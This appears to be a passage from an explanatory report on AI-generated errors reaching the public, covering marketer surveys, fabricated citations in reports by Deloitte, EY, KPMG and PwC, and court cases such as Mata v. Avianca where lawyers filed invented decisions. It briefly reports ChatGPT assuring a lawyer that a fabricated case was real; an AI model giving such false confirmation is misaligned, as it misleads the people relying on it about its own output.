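The digital agency Reading Room surveyed 75 senior UK marketers at organisations with revenue above £30 million. Of these, 27% said they always review AI output. Another 12% rarely or almost never review it, Salivio reported in July 2026. The other 61% fall somewhere in between, which could mean anything from skipping the occasional social media post to reading one newsletter in five.

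The two percentages represent about 20 and 9 people. Even if Reading Room had picked its respondents at random, the true share who always review could be anywhere from about 17% to 37%. The agency also has an interest in the result. It employs an "AI Enablement Lead", who commented on the findings, and marketers who worry about their checks are potential clients.

Optimizely, which sells software for managing marketing content, commissioned a much larger survey. The research firm Savanta questioned 2,003 marketing leaders in seven countries. Salivio (2026), in *Optimizely study finds marketers cut corners on AI*, reports that 76% spend three or more hours a week editing AI text, checking its facts or fixing its mistakes. About 40% said they lose time moving information between disconnected systems, a problem that software like Optimizely's is meant to solve.

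### Editing for tone and checking facts

Optimizely's 76% would include both a marketer who spends three hours a week rewriting AI drafts to sound like the brand and one who spends that time opening the sources of statistics. Only the second is likely to discover that a cited survey doesn't exist.

Optimizely does not fully separate the two. Its closest figure is that 48% of respondents said fact-checking and reviewing hallucinations creates extra work. The other 52% may check facts without finding it a burden, or may not check them at all.

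A quarter of the marketers said they knowingly publish off-brand AI content when deadlines are tight. Off-brand mostly means the wrong tone, and someone who publishes a clumsy slogan may still refuse to publish a wrong price. But the figure covers only faults the marketers noticed. It leaves out invented statistics they believed were real, and a marketer with no time to fix the tone probably has no time to check a statistic either.

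Answers also differed by seniority. Among top executives, 69% said their organisation was fully aligned in how it adopts AI, compared with 27% of analysts. More than half of all respondents said that leaders underestimate how much human effort AI text needs. Reading Room surveyed only senior marketers, who may not know how much their staff check.

### Errors that reached the public

The marketing agency NP Digital surveyed 565 US digital marketers who use AI, asking about their checking habits and the results. In *AI Hallucinations, Errors, and Accuracy*, Patel reports that about 36.5% said hallucinated or incorrect AI content had gone public, and another 39.8% had had close calls. Patel co-founded the agency and ends by offering its services to companies that want to produce more content "without compromising accuracy".

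Patel also writes that over 43% of marketers have seen false information go public, which contradicts the 36.5%. The higher number seems to be a mix-up, because 43.5% appears further down as the share for one type of public mistake, completely false information, next to 53.9% for inappropriate or off-brand content and 42.5% for formatting faults. PPC Land's *Nearly half of marketers encounter AI errors weekly* (2026), which dates the findings to 2 February, also gives 43.5% as the share for a type of error.

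If those percentages describe the marketers whose mistakes had gone public, the share of all marketers who had seen completely false information published is much smaller than either headline figure:

36.5% × 43.5% = 16%

That is about 90 of the 565, though this is an estimate because Patel doesn't give the base for the percentages. The figure suggests that many of the public errors in the survey involved taste or layout, which a read-through can catch.

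These figures count marketers instead of errors and leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, so they don't measure the share of errors that checks catch. The close calls are some evidence that checks work, because the bad content "almost went live" but didn't. But marketers may not have thought of an error caught early in drafting as a close call, so the figures probably undercount successful checks too.

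About 23% of the marketers felt comfortable using AI output without review. Patel later describes the same percentage as people who skip review if they trust the tool enough, but feeling comfortable skipping review isn't the same as skipping it. The change marketers most often reported was adding a round of content review. How much this helps depends on what the second reviewer does, since two people who only read the text through can both miss the same false but plausible statistic.

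### Deloitte's reports for two governments

In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report on Australia's welfare system. The government had published the 234-page report that July. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book supposedly by a colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, and knew immediately that the book didn't exist.

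According to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*, the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a judge. Stokel-Walker writes in *AI hallucinations appear to be creeping into consulting reports* that Deloitte acknowledged using generative AI. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking references, puts the refund at A$98,000. Raconteur gives A$440,000, but that was roughly the value of the whole contract.

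Raconteur counts three fabricated citations. GPTZero later checked all 141 citations and found problems with more than 30, 19 of which it classed as hallucinations. GPTZero's count is probably higher partly because its definition of a hallucination includes real sources with invented details.

Rudge spotted the book because Crawford was a colleague. A reviewer at Deloitte, or a civil servant receiving the report, would have had no reason to find the title odd and would have had to search for it in a library catalogue. Checking only what looks wrong can therefore miss a false reference that another reader would recognise immediately.

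A month later, the Canadian news outlet The Independent reported similar errors in Deloitte's health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador. Raconteur writes that the province paid C$1.6 million for the plan, which cited at least four sources that don't exist. In both cases, a government had accepted the work before someone outside the project found the errors.

### EY's report on loyalty schemes

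In December 2025, EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes. It named two partners and a senior manager as authors. It had a table of sources at the back, with a web address for each, instead of footnotes.

GPTZero checked those addresses for *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of investigations it began publishing in May 2026. Almost all were broken or fake, and more than half of the titles matched no real source. GPTZero benefits from finding errors like these and ends its investigations by inviting readers to try its product. But its findings about references are easy to test, because anyone can open a link or search for a title. Stokel-Walker tried the link to a supposed Forbes article, got an error page, and found no copy of the page in the Internet Archive.

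A dead link doesn't prove that a source was invented, since websites remove old pages. GPTZero acknowledges that the site may have either deleted one article in the table or never published it. A checker can usually find out more by searching for the title or an archived copy.

A quick search can make a fake source look real. One of the fake sources EY cited was a "Loyalty Economics Report (2022)", which it attributed to McKinsey. GPTZero found the same reference in a post on a financial technology site, published six months before EY's report. A checker who searched for the title might have found that post and taken it as confirmation. To discover that the report did not exist, they would have had to look for it among McKinsey's own publications.

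A reader could have caught other errors without opening any source, by comparing the report's figures with one another. On page 4, EY valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and stated that 30% to 50% go unused. On page 10, it gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. EY also wrote in one place that attacks had risen 89% since 2019, and in another that the rise took place between 2018 and 2019.

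EY removed the report about five months after publishing it, following GPTZero's findings. By then, more than 60 Australian newspapers had run a Canberra Times article that mentioned it. GPTZero also found ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity citing the report in answers about loyalty fraud.

News outlets gave different figures for how many of the 27 references were fake. GPTZero classed 16 (59%) as nonexistent, which Stokel-Walker rounds to 60%. Raconteur adds four that "may not exist online", making 20 (74%). This is probably the basis for the "nearly three-quarters" in Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*.

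A third number, 72%, is GPTZero's estimate of the probability that AI wrote the entire text, and is unrelated to the references. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* quotes the subject line of the press release, which misstated this as "EY report was 72% AI-generated". The best figure for nonexistent sources is 16 of 27. That may be slightly high, because GPTZero's examples of hallucinated sources include a TechCrunch link that leads to a real page listing articles on loyalty programmes, though not to the article EY named.

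### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG's *Total Experience* was a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) dates the report to 28 October 2025 and GPTZero's investigation to 12 June 2026, so the report's errors remained uncorrected for about seven and a half months.

The most quoted finding about KPMG's report on AI is that only 5 of its 45 citations were accurate. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* also reports that 40 of the 45 titles were fake. In the KPMG instalment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero matched 28 of those 40 citations to real sources, but their titles, authors or dates were wrong. The other 12 were too vague to trace, partly because consultancies often print only a title, a publisher and a year, with no web address.

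GPTZero classed 16 of the 28 as hallucinations and was unsure about the other 12. It also judged whether each traceable source supported what KPMG had written. Putting its two sets of verdicts together gives this result:

| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Citations | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Some details wrong, verdict unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
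| Details wrong, classed as a hallucination | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Too vague to trace | 12 | not judged | not judged | not judged |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while six of the 16 "hallucinated" ones did. For example, KPMG gave the wrong title and author for a YouGov study done for Salesforce, but the study supports KPMG's claim. A reviewer who checked only whether each reference was correct would have flagged that claim and approved others that were false.

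The more serious problem was misdescribed sources. KPMG cited a Microsoft page about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents at work, but the agents on that page are people. KPMG also cited a 2019 press release to support a claim about a Japanese railway's AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. Anyone who read either page would have seen the problem. Checking references wouldn't have caught every error, because some of the false claims had no source. For example, KPMG described Sara, a robot assistant at the airline Emirates, as a chatbot that can change passengers' flights, which Sara can't do.

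Emailing the organisations in the case studies before publication could have exposed some of these false claims. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them, and that the Financial Times verified the errors. KPMG then withdrew the report, according to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*.

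Based on the errors, GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations, claims or sources. Citations 32 to 40 are weak evidence that someone may have checked in places. They are formatted differently from the rest and include four of the five accurate citations, which GPTZero attributes to human editing or a better tool. If a person did edit them, they improved the references without making sure that the sources supported the text.

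### PwC, Accenture and the question of cause

In July 2026 GPTZero examined four reports by PwC Middle East. In the PwC instalment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*, it classed only four citations as fake, but many more were to real sources that didn't contain what PwC attributed to them. In one report, PwC cited the International Energy Agency for its claim that China had 13 million charging points for electric vehicles. The agency's figure is 3.58 million public charging points, and 13 million matches its count of electric cars sold in China.

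Another PwC report claimed that four governments were using a PwC system called Citizen Pulse. None of the cited pages mentions the system. PwC staff were in the best position to check this claim, since they could have asked colleagues whether the product had any such customers. GPTZero found that PwC had once run surveys in Australia under the same name, so the AI tool may have confused the two.

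A more recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI caused an error. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) covers three papers linked to the consultancy Accenture. Despite the headline, the article explains that the 31 citations GPTZero flagged include real publications with wrong titles, authors or dates. Only one paper, an agriculture report produced with IE University, was an official Accenture publication. GPTZero flagged 15 of its 89 citations.

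Accenture told the Financial Times that it had found "human error" in the agriculture report and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it reached that conclusion. People do mistype references, and citation software also introduces mistakes. But the cause makes little difference to the check. The report claimed that AI had improved the detection of a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador, but GPTZero found that the cited study was about Africa. A reviewer who opened the study would have caught this whether a person or a machine had written the sentence.

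### What the firms' checks missed

EY responded that it takes accuracy seriously, has an "organisation-wide commitment to the responsible use of AI", and was reviewing how the report came to be published. It said the report was not connected to work for any client. IE University promised to strengthen its safeguards.

It is unclear from these statements whether anyone was required to open the references. The procedures may not have included that step, or someone may have skipped it because they were short of time. A reviewer may also have seen a plausible list of well-known publishers and approved it. Shaun Cremins, an independent consultant, told Raconteur that the use of AI in consultancies varies "by team, by partner, by the nature of the engagement". If checking varies in the same way, a firm with a sound policy can still publish a report that nobody has checked against its sources.

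Lack of time alone is a weak excuse for not checking references. The students who verified difficult research claims in the *HalluHard* study needed about five minutes for each. At that rate, checking EY's 27 references would have taken two and a quarter hours, KPMG's 45 less than four hours, and Deloitte's 141 about 12 hours, on a contract worth A$440,000. Checking only whether each source existed would have been faster and would have exposed most of EY's errors, but few of PwC's.

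We can't tell from these cases how often consultancies' checks fail. When a reviewer deletes an invented source from a draft, nobody outside the firm hears about it, so only the failures reach the news. AI use in the industry is common enough that there could be many successful checks. The Management Consultancies Association, a trade body whose members include Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, told Raconteur that 76% of firms in its survey use AI for research and about two-thirds use it to generate written content. Its chief executive, Tamzen Isaacson, said firms combine AI with human expertise to ensure accuracy.

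The closest figure to a total comes from Stokel-Walker's article, which reports that by May 2026 GPTZero had run more than 3,000 consultancy documents through its software and found six reports that it considered full of fake citations, broken links and contradictory statistics. That is about 0.2% of the documents, but it isn't an error rate, because it covers only the worst reports found so far and it is unclear how many of the documents involved AI. A scan for fake references can also miss a real source that doesn't support the text, which was the main problem at PwC.

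GPTZero chose to scan the major consultancies' reports, which journalists and AI tools often reuse. A local accountant's newsletter or a hotel's blog is unlikely to get the same attention, so an invented survey in one could stay online for years without anyone reporting it.

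## Why do lawyers still file invented court citations?

In many of the incidents that lawyers have explained, someone read the brief before filing it, but nobody opened the decisions it cited. Court filings get much closer attention than most business writing. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up each case cited, and a judge who can't find one will often describe the problem in a published decision. These decisions have become the most detailed public record of what happens when people don't check AI-generated text.

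### What a citation check involves

Lawyers support the arguments in a brief by citing earlier court decisions. Each citation gives the case name, the court, the year, and the volume and page where the decision appears. US lawyers usually look up citations in Westlaw or Lexis, the two main subscription databases. A full check has four steps, and each catches a different kind of error.

| Step | What the checker does | Error it catches |
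|---|---|---|
| Find the case | Looks up the citation in a legal database and compares the name, court and year | An invented case |
| Read the decision | Confirms that the court decided what the brief attributes to it (the "holding") | A real case that doesn't support the argument |
| Compare the quotations | Searches the decision for the exact words | An invented or altered quotation |
| Confirm that it is still good law | Uses a citator, a service that lists what later courts did with the case | A decision that a later court has overturned |

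Even the first step can go wrong if the checker hurries. An invented case may have the same volume and page number as a real one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real case at that location. A checker who clicks the link and sees a real decision may not notice that the case name is different.

Citators can also give false reassurance. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for a point it doesn't support will pass a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. A quick skim may also confirm that the case concerns a related area of law. Catching this error requires reading the part of the decision that the brief relies on.

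These steps cover the law in a brief but not the evidence. In a New Mexico murder appeal, a brief included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Someone could have checked every case in the brief and still missed the false testimony, because finding it meant checking the trial record.

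### Mata v. Avianca

The first high-profile case of this kind began as an injury claim against the airline Avianca. One of the passenger's lawyers researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. The lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it answered yes. A second lawyer signed the brief without looking up the cases.

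Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the decisions. The judge asked for copies, and the passenger's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had generated. On 22 June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the finding that the two lawyers acted in bad faith through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court.

Looking up *Varghese* in a legal database would have exposed it in minutes, though this might not have worked for a short time after the ruling. The judge attached the fake decision to the ruling as an example, with a watermark warning against citing it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both copied in its full text, including links to other fake cases, and took a few days to remove it. Only one other court has cited *Varghese* since, when disciplining a lawyer for citing hallucinated cases.

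### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. By 10 October 2026, his database contained 2,184 decisions worldwide, including 1,492 from the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 on 23 November.

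People representing themselves account for most of the US decisions. Vaquill downloaded the data in October and counted 885 entries involving them (59%) and 587 involving a lawyer (39%). Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Part of the early rise may be due to how cases were found, because Charlotin only started looking for them in 2025 and people now send in new ones.

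Worldwide, the growth appears to have stopped in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Late entries may reverse some of this fall. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 recorded for the quarter so far, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

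Canada had a similar rise from a lower base. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports a search of published decisions for the phrases judges use when they can't verify a citation. Between January 2024 and 10 March 2026, courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions. There were 7 such decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. People representing themselves had submitted the fake cases in 87 of the 111 decisions (78%).

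The Canadian total of 211 is a minimum, because judges in 54 of the decisions didn't identify the fake cases. But AI may not have generated all of them, since courts found or presumed that it had in 82 decisions and didn't establish the source in the other 29. Macintosh Zheng is developing a tool for verifying citations and so has a commercial interest in the problem, though anyone can look up the decisions.

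The barrister Matthew Lee's separate tracker for the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

### What the counts leave out

Charlotin includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which the court did not confirm that AI was involved. Each entry is a decision, so a brief with twenty fake cases counts the same as a brief with one. A dispute can also appear more than once, as with a Maryland case that has two entries for the same day in January 2026.

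An entry doesn't necessarily mean the judge punished anyone, because the database includes warnings and orders to explain. Other counts are based on different criteria and are lower. In early June 2026, when Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, Lexis had attached its warning about unverifiable citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw a similar one to 797.

All three counts miss fake citations that nobody noticed, as well as errors that an opposing lawyer spotted but the court never mentioned in writing. Contracts and letters of advice rarely come before a judge, so a law firm could send clients AI-generated errors for years without appearing in the database.

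The counts can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings they prepare with AI. The 361 US decisions in 2026 about lawyers' hallucinated material would represent about 3.6% of AI-assisted filings if there were 10,000 such filings, or about 0.04% if there were a million. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes Charlotin's total, then 719, as a drop in the ocean of US litigation.

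In July 2025, MPR News (2025) quoted Charlotin as suspecting there were "many, many, many more" cases than the 206 then listed. In November 2026, however, Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Both remarks can be true, since even several times the recorded number would be small compared with all the documents lawyers file.

### Which errors courts catch

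The database also records what was wrong with each filing. In a copy from early 2026, the 50 latest entries cover 13 to 26 January. Of those filings, 47 contained at least one fabricated item, nearly always an invented case. A false quotation, a misrepresented source or an outdated authority appeared in 23, usually alongside something fabricated.

For those 47 filings, looking up every case before filing would have revealed a problem, and the lawyer could then have checked the rest of the draft more carefully. Of the 18 entries involving lawyers in private practice or recorded only as "lawyer", 17 included fabricated material. Fabrications are among the easiest errors to find, so it is harder to blame them on the difficulty of legal research.

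The proportions among undetected errors are probably different, because courts are likely to catch a larger share of invented cases than of misdescribed ones. A judge can spot an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real decision to discover that a lawyer has misdescribed it.

### Who gets caught

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, is the most detailed analysis of the lawyers involved. It covers 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, dated June 2023 to October 2025, in which a court or opposing lawyer suspected or showed that AI had caused errors in a lawyer's filing. The database doesn't record firm size, so Pfefferkorn looked it up for each firm.

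| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| 101 to 700 lawyers | 5 | 4% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 2% |
| Government offices | 2 | 2% |

About 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. This doesn't show that small firms check less carefully, because Pfefferkorn doesn't compare the figure with how many lawyers work at firms of each size or how many briefs they file. Small practices make up most of the American legal profession, so they would make up most of the list even if every firm were equally careless.

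Small firms have fewer people to check a brief. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, limited support and family or health problems, all of which caused mistakes before AI existed. A lawyer working alone has to both write and check the brief, and may turn to AI because no one else is there to help with the research.

Plaintiffs filed the faulty document in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%. Only 34 of the 114 decisions identified an AI tool, and 18 of those mentioned ChatGPT. Vaquill found that, by October 2026, 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. These numbers can't show which tool is safest, because so many entries don't name a tool and popular tools appear more often.

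### How lawyers explained themselves

Judges often order lawyers to explain how fake cases got into a brief, and the replies are the best available evidence of what went wrong inside the firm. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (September 2025) collects these replies from court records around the US. The lawyers had reason to shift the blame because they were trying to avoid punishment, but many still admitted that they hadn't opened the cases.

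Lawyers most often blamed an assistant. In at least seven of the accounts, the filing lawyer relied on someone else's draft or research. A Florida lawyer with little experience of appeals hired a freelance paralegal to help with a brief, then read, finalised and filed it without looking at the authorities it cited. A New York lawyer whose husband had recently died reviewed a clerk's draft but "did not check the citations". Both lawyers describe reading the draft, but a reader can easily miss an invented case that sounds plausible.

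Some lawyers said they hadn't known that AI could invent cases. One in California used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on briefs, and nearly all the quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer told the court that they hadn't checked the quotations against more reliable sources because they hadn't known about the problem. Ignorance was a more believable excuse in 2023 than it is now. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) quotes the law librarian Carla Wale, who is surprised that "people are still doing this when it's been in the news".

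Lawyers repeatedly gave deadlines as a reason. An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief, asked a paralegal to write it and did not have time to review it carefully. Lawyers in Michigan said they normally verified AI text before filing, but lost their internet connection as a midnight deadline approached and missed errors in the notes describing five cases. If their account is accurate, the firm had a procedure for checking AI text but left it so late that any delay could prevent it.

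Text can also change after someone has checked it. A lawyer in Washington DC did research with an AI tool from Lexis, then edited the brief with the writing software Grammarly and ProWritingAid. The lawyer told the court they hadn't known that quotations had been added. They also admitted ignoring Lexis's warning to double-check its citations, so the editing software may not have caused all the errors. But anyone who uses AI to polish a brief needs to compare the quotations with the originals after the last edit.

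Some people may not realise that they are using AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during a web search. Banning ChatGPT but allowing ordinary web searches would not have prevented this.

### Where the check failed in three cases

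Most briefs pass through several people, and each can assume that another has checked the citations. Three US cases show this happening at different stages.

In the Arizona case *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, a law firm gave the work to a brief writer whom the lawyer described as "experienced and credentialed". The lawyer told the court that neither they nor the supervising staff attorney had knowingly submitted false citations, and that they had relied on the writer's past performance. Charlotin's entry lists 3 fabricated cases, 5 false quotations and 6 misrepresented cases. Checking that each case existed would have directly caught only the fabricated ones. The supervisor or the lawyer would have had to read the decisions to find the other 11 problems.

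A magistrate judge found that the lawyer had broken the federal rule on verifying filings and imposed several sanctions. In January 2026, another ruling reversed them all but reinstated two on other grounds. Those two sanctions struck the brief and withdrew the special permission that let the lawyer appear in the case without being admitted to practice in that court.

Lawyers from outside a state often work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted there who helps them file documents. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing AI-generated authorities. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility, and the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two.

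Local counsel would be a useful final checker, but only with enough time to check. If the main author sends a brief an hour before the deadline, the local lawyer can either file it unchecked or check it and risk missing the deadline. The author could avoid this by sending the citations a day early, while still finishing the argument.

The third case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, involved Butler Snow, which Pfefferkorn lists among the firms with 101 to 700 lawyers. The firm was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system. One of its lawyers drafted a motion and sent it to a more senior colleague, who added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. The first lawyer then filed the motion without checking the new citations. The head of the practice group, whose name was also on the motion, did not check them either.

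The law firm Butler Snow required approval before anyone used AI for legal research. A senior lawyer there knew about the policy and used ChatGPT anyway. In July 2025 a federal judge publicly reprimanded that lawyer and two colleagues, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The judge did not sanction the firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse.

Here the person reviewing the draft introduced the errors. The author might reasonably have thought that a senior colleague's changes made the motion more reliable, and had no instruction to check them. The policy restricted who could use AI, but nothing in the filing process caught the invented citations once someone broke that rule. If the person filing the motion had looked up every case in the final version, they would have found the invented ones, regardless of who had added them or whether that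 person had permission to use AI.

### Corrected briefs with new errors

Some lawyers repeat the mistake after their opponent or the judge has pointed it out. In a New York mortgage case described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opposing lawyer found that an opening brief cited six cases that didn't exist. The lawyer who filed it called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases in response. A later reply acknowledged "a serious error" but also cited fake cases. The appeal papers had 23 fake citations in total.

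In June 2026, Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had filed a corrected brief with more fake cases in it. Lawyers making corrections are under even more pressure than the first time. They may ask an AI tool for better citations, but those need checking too.

A lawyer who deletes an invented case from a brief also has to find a real authority for the sentence that cited it, or delete that sentence too. The invented case may be the only reason the sentence is there. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case from December 2025, lawyers removed invented cases but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported, which the judge called a coverup.

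### Are specialist legal tools safer?

Legal research software companies have marketed their own AI tools as more reliable than general chatbots. Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives the results to a model to use in its answer. When the collection contains only real decisions, the model can rely less on its memory, but it can still misread the decisions or combine them incorrectly.

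*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), the best-known test of these tools, is now mainly of historical interest. The tests were run in 2024 on products from Lexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. UNC Law Library reports that the products hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates include answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that didn't support them, so they don't show how often the tools invented cases.

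Those rates were still high enough to make checking essential. At a 17% rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer, if errors occurred independently. If the questions were as hard as those in the test, a lawyer who had used the tool for a week without noticing an error had more likely missed one than received none.

The companies have changed their products since then, and general models have improved. The more recent *HalluHard* study included difficult legal questions but tested only general models, so it doesn't measure how often current legal tools fail.

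Court decisions confirm that errors still get through. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals case from April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, another Thomson Reuters product. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

A familiar brand can also make people think they have already checked their citations. Lawyers have trusted the Westlaw name for decades. A Louisiana lawyer told a court that they had "mistakenly verified" citations with Westlaw Precision, which includes AI-assisted research, instead of looking them up in Westlaw's ordinary database. Whether or not the tool had invented any cases, the lawyer needed to see the decisions rather than another AI-generated answer about them. Some software can now compare a brief's citations with a database automatically, but a lawyer still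 has to judge whether a real case supports the argument.

### Have sanctions changed practice?

Courts have long held lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file, whoever or whatever wrote it. Their responses to AI errors vary widely. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, or about 20%, recorded a professional sanction. Payments of more than $1 appeared in 158 entries, some of which also recorded a professional sanction. The median payment was $3,000, and the payments include opponents' legal fees as well as penalties.

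The largest penalty was $110,204, in *Couvrette*. In New York, a judge ended a case by ruling against the side whose lawyer had filed false citations, and ordered that lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A lawyer in Hawaii paid only $100 but told 404 Media that the resulting news article had hurt business, so the size of a penalty doesn't reflect all the harm to the lawyer.

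Judges can disagree about the same filing. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Canadian responses are also uneven. In *Inconsistent consequences*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) reviewed 177 decisions and found that courts and tribunals imposed no consequence in 60. Personal costs orders against lawyers ranged from C$100 to C$17,550. A tribunal later ordered a lawyer to pay C$31,150 to Ontario's legal regulator. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure in Canada.

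The early penalties didn't stop lawyers from filing invented citations. *Mata* was reported around the world, yet US decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* wrote that there would be fewer cases to cite if fines and embarrassment worked. But far more lawyers were using AI by then, so the share of them who failed to check could have fallen even as the number of cases grew.

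The decline during 2026 may have little to do with sanctions. Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools. If models invent fewer cases, fewer will reach court, even when lawyers check no more carefully than before.

The kinds of errors that remain can help tell the two explanations apart. If more lawyers were opening the cases they cite, false quotations and misdescribed holdings should become rarer along with invented cases. If the models have improved but lawyers' habits haven't, these subtler errors should make up a growing share of the total. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law. This favours the second explanation, although it is one court's impression and not a count.

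Courts also reward honesty after an error more visibly than they reward checking beforehand. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, two lawyers received punishment that included six-month suspensions. They might have avoided part of it by disclosing their use of AI and apologising. Candour helps the court repair the damage, but by then the opposing side has spent time looking for cases that don't exist.

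Sanctions have the most direct effect when they change how a particular lawyer works. After *Parker v. Labat*, a Georgia case from January 2026, the lawyer must attach a sworn statement to every document they file in that court, confirming that they have personally checked all its citations and quotations. This makes it harder to blame an assistant, though a lawyer could still sign the statement without doing the work. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who were involved in more than one case by October 2025, including one who had four in 30 days.

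A Texas lawyer whose law clerk had used AI proposed a more practical rule, which now requires staff who help draft a document to hand over a printout of every case it cites, with the relevant passage marked. The clerk has to find each decision, and the lawyer can read the passage without repeating the search. The printouts would have to come from a legal database, since the lawyers in *Mata* also produced copies of their invented cases.

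## What do newsrooms and publishers check, and what gets through?

At a well-staffed news organisation, several people read a story before publication, which is more scrutiny than AI drafts get in most businesses. AI errors still reach readers, mainly because the later checks depend on the reporter having seen the source.

### The checks a newsroom already has

Job titles vary and small outlets combine roles, but a traditional newsroom has up to four people who might catch an error.

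| Role | What this person usually checks | Why an invented quotation can get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Facts and quotations, against notes, recordings and documents | The reporter thinks the AI tool copied the words from the source |
| Desk editor | Whether the story is clear, fair, complete and legally safe | The quotation suits the story and sounds like the speaker |
| Copy editor | Spelling, grammar, names, dates and figures that don't add up | The sentence is grammatical and the speaker's name and title are right |
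| Fact-checker | Each claim, against a source | The fact-checker may rely on the reporter's notes, which already contain the quotation |

Newsrooms built these checks to catch human mistakes and misconduct, such as a misheard word or a libellous accusation. Before AI, a reporter who printed a quotation that nobody had said had usually made it up on purpose, so editors could reasonably trust quotations from an honest colleague. But an AI tool can now put a made-up quotation into an honest reporter's notes.

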